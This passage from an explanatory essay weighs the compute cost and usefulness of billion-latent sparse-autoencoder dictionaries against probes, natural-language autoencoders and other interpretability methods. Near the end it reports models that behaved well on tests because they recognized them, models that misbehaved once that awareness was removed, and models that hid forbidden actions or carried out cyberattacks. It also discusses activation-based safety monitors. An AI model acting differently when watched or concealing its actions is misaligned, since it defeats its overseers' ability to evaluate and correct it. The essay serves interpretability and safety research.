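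The checks for 100 separate dictionaries would take 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four times the compute for training Grok 4, and cost $10 billion. A developer who only wanted to know how good the labels were overall could check a random sample. Testing 10,000 latents would give the share of accurate labels to within about one percentage point, but it wouldn't show which of the untested labels were wrong.

Even the full check tests only whether the concept is present when the latent fires, not whether the latent fires every time the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found the second harder to measure rigorously at scale. Missed cases matter for safety because a latent for deception that fires only on some kinds of deception could give false reassurance.

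People couldn't read the finished list in full, because a billion labels would take about 32 years at one per second without breaks. The list also wouldn't show how the model uses its features. Anthropic notes that researchers would still have to find the circuits that connect them. A billion latents form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs.

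## Can the cost be lowered or avoided?

Training a dictionary takes about 2dn FLOP per token, nearly all of it in the encoder. The number of tokens probably has to grow in proportion to n, so total compute would grow as n². Researchers have several ways to reduce the encoder's compute, but getting enough examples of rare features is harder. Some of the largest interpretability teams no longer aim for a complete list.

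### Sending each token to one small dictionary

In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) split the dictionary into N smaller ones, called experts, and use a router to pick one expert for each token. This avoids most of the encoder's computation. Many large language models split their layers in the same way.

The router has one vector of d numbers per expert. It takes the dot product of each vector with the activations, converts the results into probabilities, and sends the token to the expert with the highest probability. That expert works like an ordinary dictionary that keeps only its k strongest latents. An extra term in the training objective pushes the router to use all the experts equally.

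The encoder computes only n/N latents per token, so it does about N times less work. In tests on the smallest GPT-2, Switch dictionaries often reached the same reconstruction error as ordinary ones with roughly a tenth of the compute. Among dictionaries of the same size, Switch dictionaries with up to 128 experts matched an older design that uses a sparsity penalty, but did slightly worse than the best ordinary ones.

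Part of the loss comes from duplication. Some features, such as text being a question, occur with every topic, so several experts need their own copy. In the Switch dictionaries, 5–10% of latents had a near-duplicate, compared with almost none in an ordinary dictionary. The loss also depends on which part of the model the activations come from. With eight experts, explained variance fell only from 96.1% to 95.5% for Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, but from 78.2% to 73.3% for the combined output of the neurons in one GPT-2 layer.

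With a fixed number of experts, this design saves only a constant factor. The saving could grow if larger dictionaries had more experts, until the router itself became expensive. Training the router takes about 6dN FLOP per token, so with sparse updates the total is

cost per token ≈ 2dn/N + 6dN

The compute per token is lowest when N = √(n/3), and it then grows only as the square root of n. The table applies the formula to a billion latents, with d = 10,000 and 2.5 trillion training tokens.

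| Experts | Latents per expert | FLOP to train the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 | 125 million | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 128 | 7.8 million | 4 × 10²³ |
| 18,000 | 56,000 | 5.5 × 10²¹ |

If the row for 128 experts is right, dictionaries for all 100 layers of a model would take about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is less than half the upper limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for most 2026 Claude models, whereas 100 ordinary dictionaries would take up to 50 times that limit. Anthropic's claim that finding a complete set of features would take more compute than training the model could therefore be wrong at a billion latents per layer.

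The calculation assumes that a billion latents in a Switch dictionary are as useful as a billion in an ordinary one. Mudide and colleagues found that the gap in quality narrowed as dictionaries grew. But the largest dictionary they compared at equal compute per token had about 197,000 latents, and a billion is about 5,000 times as many.

Using many more experts could also make duplication worse. If each of 18,000 experts needed its own copies of 10,000 common features, the copies would take up 18% of the dictionary. Every feature active on a token would also have to be in the same expert, which is a problem for texts that mix subjects in unusual ways.

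Switch dictionaries often perform no better than ordinary ones, which *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) attributes to overlap between experts. The paper's design, Scale SAE, sends each token to at least two experts and keeps the strongest latents across them. Using two experts instead of one doubles the encoder's computation, but if there are 128 experts, this is still a small fraction of the computation needed to run them all.

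Once the encoder needs this little compute, running the language model to get the activations becomes a major part of the total. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 5 × 10²³ FLOP to process 2.5 trillion tokens, slightly more than it takes to train a 128-expert dictionary. But a single pass supplies the activations for every layer, so covering more layers doesn't require running the model again.

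By the same formula, training even a trillion latents for one layer would take about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the best number of experts, including the compute to run the language model. That is only about a third more than the training compute for Grok 4, but there would still be far too little text to train that many latents.

### Using less memory

Routing doesn't reduce the number of parameters, so a billion latents still need about 320 terabytes of memory during training. Storing the parameters and their running averages with fewer bits reduces this, as long as the rounding doesn't ruin the result.

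Goodfire's *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* tested eleven combinations of precision on one layer of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Qwen2.5-3B. Using 16 bits for the parameters and 8 for the running averages reduced memory for a dictionary of 262,144 latents from 49.6 to 22.5 gibibytes and made each training step 1.4 times as fast.

A separate technique recomputes the largest intermediate results in pieces instead of storing them. It roughly halved memory use again but made each step take 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. With both techniques, Goodfire fit the language model and a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. That run lasted only 200 steps, and the largest dictionary whose quality Goodfire measured had half as many latents.

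At the speed of that run, training a million latents on 2,500 tokens each would take about six days. Training a billion would take about 14,000 years on one such chip, because the number of latents and the number of tokens would each be about 950 times larger. Low precision lowers the constant in the cost formula but does not change the exponent. For a billion latents with d = 10,000, it would reduce memory to about 6 bytes per parameter, or 120 terabytes in total.

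The effect on quality depends on the test. On 113 classification tasks, dictionaries trained with 8-bit running averages did as well as those trained at full precision. But on the first token of a sequence, where Gemma's activations are about 14 times their usual size, their reconstruction error was 23 times that of a full-precision dictionary. Goodfire had left first tokens out of training, so this comparison tested how well the dictionaries handled unfamiliar inputs.

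*Stochastic rounding* fixed most of the problem. It rounds a number up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct, so small adjustments add up instead of disappearing. It reduced the error to about twice that of the full-precision dictionary and slowed training by only 1.6%.

We can't tell from these results how low precision affects a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens. The trouble came from large activations, and another kind of token that was left out but had small activations caused none. The results do show that a standard benchmark can miss a serious failure on unusual inputs, so a cheaper billion-latent dictionary would need tests aimed at its rarest latents.

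### Sharing parts between latents or layers

Another way to reduce the encoder's work is to *factorise* it, building each latent's reading from parts shared with other latents. For example, an encoder could compute two lists of about 32,000 numbers each and assign each latent one number from each list. If a latent fires only when both its numbers are positive, about 63,000 dot products are enough for a billion latents.

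In this extreme version, the compute per token grows as the square root of n, as it does with the best number of experts. But every latent represents two broader properties occurring together, like "blue" and "square", so many of the billion latents might only be combinations of the same 63,000 properties.

A milder version uses many small groups. If each group has two lists of eight numbers, 16 dot products are enough for 64 latents, which reduces the encoder's work to a quarter at every dictionary size. Latents in the same group would still have to share parts, even if their features had nothing in common.

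Neighboring layers could also share one dictionary. If each group of ten layers used the same latents and directions, a 100-layer model would need ten dictionaries instead of 100. Sharing can reduce the number of dictionaries by at most a factor equal to the number of layers, so this saving too is only a constant factor. It depends on features keeping nearly the same direction from layer to layer, which a crosscoder doesn't require.

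### Getting more examples of rare features

None of these designs reduces how many times a feature has to appear in the training text, but choosing text where the feature is more common can reduce how much text is needed. Suppose a particular coffee shop comes up once in a billion tokens of ordinary text but once in a million tokens of San Francisco reviews. Collecting 2,500 mentions would then take 2.5 trillion tokens of ordinary text or 2.5 billion tokens of reviews.

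Someone who cares only about the subject of the reviews could train a dictionary on them, and it would need only about a million latents to include features of that frequency. With d = 10,000, training it would take 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the compute for the billion-latent dictionary.

Covering everything this way would take a thousand such dictionaries, even if their subjects never overlapped. Together they would work like a Switch dictionary, except that a person would do the router's job of choosing which one to use. Training them all would take a thousandth of the compute of a single complete dictionary, but the same 2.5 trillion tokens. Selecting text makes a shop's mentions easier to find but can't add any, so a shop mentioned only 500 times in the whole corpus will still have only 500 mentions in the selected text.

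A developer could have a language model write new texts about the shop, but someone would have to know that the shop matters. Any selection of texts has this limit, because people can't collect texts about a property they haven't thought of. Training on chat transcripts can give a dictionary a latent for refusal, but researchers already knew that models refuse requests in chats.

Selection also risks poor performance on whatever it leaves out. Goodfire excluded first tokens from its dictionaries' training. At full precision, each dictionary's error on those tokens was higher than its own error on ordinary tokens, by a factor of 2.8 with 32,768 latents and 17 with 131,072.

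Gradients might provide more information from each example. A gradient measures how much a small change in each of the d activations would change the model's later results. A dictionary that used this information could prioritize features that affect what the model does, even if they contribute little to the reconstruction error.

Anthropic's *Jacobian lens* uses gradients without a dictionary. It averages them over many text positions to get one linear map for each layer, which converts activations into tokens that name the concepts. An improved version described in October 2026 first sorts the activations into clusters and mostly discards the ones whose gradients give poor results. This version finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. The lens probably struggles with concepts that no single token names, because its output is tokens.

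### Looking for one concept at a time

If a researcher already knows which concept to look for, a probe is much cheaper than a dictionary, and it can be trained on texts written or selected to contain the concept. Making a thousand examples of a rare concept may take an afternoon, while a dictionary's training data might need trillions of tokens to include as many.

Goodfire's results suggest that probes are also more accurate. On the same 113 tasks, classifiers that used at most five latents scored between 0.77 and 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe on the full activations scored 0.93. The five-latent limit gives the probe an advantage, but the classifiers' scores didn't improve as dictionaries grew from 32,768 to 524,288 latents, so there is little sign that larger dictionaries would close the gap.

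Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in its 2025 essay *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*. Classifiers built from latents mostly worked no better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar kinds of text, though the team had expected them to because they would be easier to interpret. Using dictionaries to make models forget specific knowledge also gave poor results.

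The essay's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had behaved perfectly on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, in part because it had become better at recognizing tests. When researchers found a direction that represented this awareness and subtracted it from the activations, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Dictionaries did no better than this simple method, but the researchers had to suspect test awareness before they could use it.

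### Translating activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of latents with ordinary language. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the model under study. One receives a token's activations and writes a description of them. The other, which has only the layers up to the one the activations came from, reads the description and tries to rebuild the activations.

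Both copies first learn from summaries of the text that led up to each token. Reinforcement learning then rewards the writer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reader learns to reconstruct better. The summaries alone explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and the finished NLAs explained 60–80%. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained a roughly similar share, at least 65%, though the models and layers differ.

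An NLA has no n to choose. It can describe a San Francisco coffee shop without a latent for that shop, as long as the writer can put the idea into words. It also takes far less memory to train than a dictionary with 20 trillion parameters. But with a 100-billion-parameter writer, a 300-token description takes about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP, three times as much as reading one token with an ordinary billion-latent dictionary.

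NLAs can reveal problems nobody was looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA descriptions showed that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

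The descriptions also contain false details. If a text mentions a historical dynasty, for example, the NLA may name a king who doesn't appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs on neighboring tokens. The forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that nothing in the reconstruction objective requires an accurate description, and argues that Anthropic's results show most of the claims are implausible.

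This weakness matters most for rare features. If an NLA's description correctly mentions a coffee shop but gives the wrong one, it has captured a common feature and missed the rare one. NLA descriptions are therefore more useful for forming hypotheses than for counting what a model represents.

### Reading neurons directly

If neurons are already interpretable, as Cammarata proposes, there is no dictionary to train. In an experiment relevant to whether rare features exist, he trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller versions, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds.

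If language models work the same way, a small model may have no separate feature for a particular coffee shop, and a larger dictionary couldn't find one. But this evidence comes from image models, and text contains many more rare names than images contain kinds of car.

Neurons may also take little effort to read because few of them matter on any given token. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) cites a result from Goodfire's companion paper on neurons, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in mixture-of-experts models increased prediction error by only 2.9%. However, testingthewaters cautions that nobody outside the major labs knows whether these results apply to their unpublished architectures.

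### Why two laboratories changed course

Google DeepMind's team gave dictionaries lower priority mainly because they weren't useful enough, rather than because they cost too much. The team had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, but in hindsight it couldn't say what a lower error meant or how low it had to be. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* concludes that the method "didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment".

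The essay recommends measuring progress on *proxy tasks*, concrete tests that stand in for a real safety problem, such as discovering a goal that someone has trained a model to hide. It still rates dictionaries highly for finding unexpected things. For example, dictionaries helped show that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place. To study a concept that is already known, the team advises building a dataset and trying simple methods before complicated ones.

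Anthropic's change of priorities in December 2026 had more to do with urgency. Lindsey writes that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Models have also carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why.

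According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is working well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it. These monitors already run in production, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defense.

Neither company has given up dictionaries altogether. In June 2026, Anthropic described them as valuable for studying worrying behavior. Researchers take a transcript in which a model behaved badly, see which latents were active, and use those latents to check other transcripts. The main complaints were that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of activations to interpret, and that many latents are "boring" because they track syntax or particular words.

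In one experiment, Anthropic reduced this clutter by averaging the activations over a whole message and training a dictionary on the averages. If 100 latents are active per token, an ordinary dictionary gives 100,000 readings for a 1,000-token message, and an averaged one gives 100. When a chatbot got a number puzzle wrong, the ordinary latents mostly reflected numbers and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged latent was about wrong answers to such puzzles.

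A judging model rated the averaged latents as the more complete description of a message 77% of the time. They were less useful for identifying a particular message among ten (74% correct, compared with 95% for ordinary latents). Averaging therefore loses specific details, which would include most of the rare features in a billion-entry list. That loss may be acceptable for this kind of safety work.

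### The case for continuing to scale

Supporters of larger dictionaries can reply that the disappointing tests used small ones. The tests of the atomic theory partly support the hope that mixed latents will separate as dictionaries grow. Mudide and colleagues also argue that finding every feature of a frontier model will require very wide dictionaries, and they treat the cost as a problem that better designs can solve.

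Goodfire's flat scores on the 113 tasks are evidence against this hope, at least for dictionaries of up to half a million latents. But the tasks test only concepts that people had already named, and a complete dictionary would be most valuable for unnamed ones.

A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* objects more broadly that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world. The team concedes that this may be true and says its members disagree about how much undirected research to do. It also can't rule out that fully reverse-engineering a model would work with enough time. But it thinks researchers already favor such work because they enjoy it, so the next project should usually be more practical.

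### What is lost without a list

The original reason for taking models apart was to find problems before anyone knew to look for them. testingthewaters quotes a 2021 paper by Anthropic researchers, which pointed out that people were still discovering unknown capabilities in models years after training. A probe can't find problems no one has thought of, because someone has to choose the concept it detects.

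NLAs and averaged dictionaries can reveal surprises, but only in the texts that researchers give them. If a model represents a certain kind of user as an enemy, its activations may show nothing unusual until such a user appears. With a complete list of features, a researcher could find that feature first and then look for texts that activate it. The list could also support an argument that a model lacks some dangerous concept, which researchers can't establish by reading transcripts and finding nothing unusual, however many they read.

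A real dictionary of a billion latents would offer less than this. It could list only features that occur often enough in the text it was trained on, so it would have no latent for a model's response to a secret password that never appears in that text. Researchers would also have to assume that the model lacks any feature the dictionary doesn't list, even though the dictionaries for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet left part of those models' activations unexplained.
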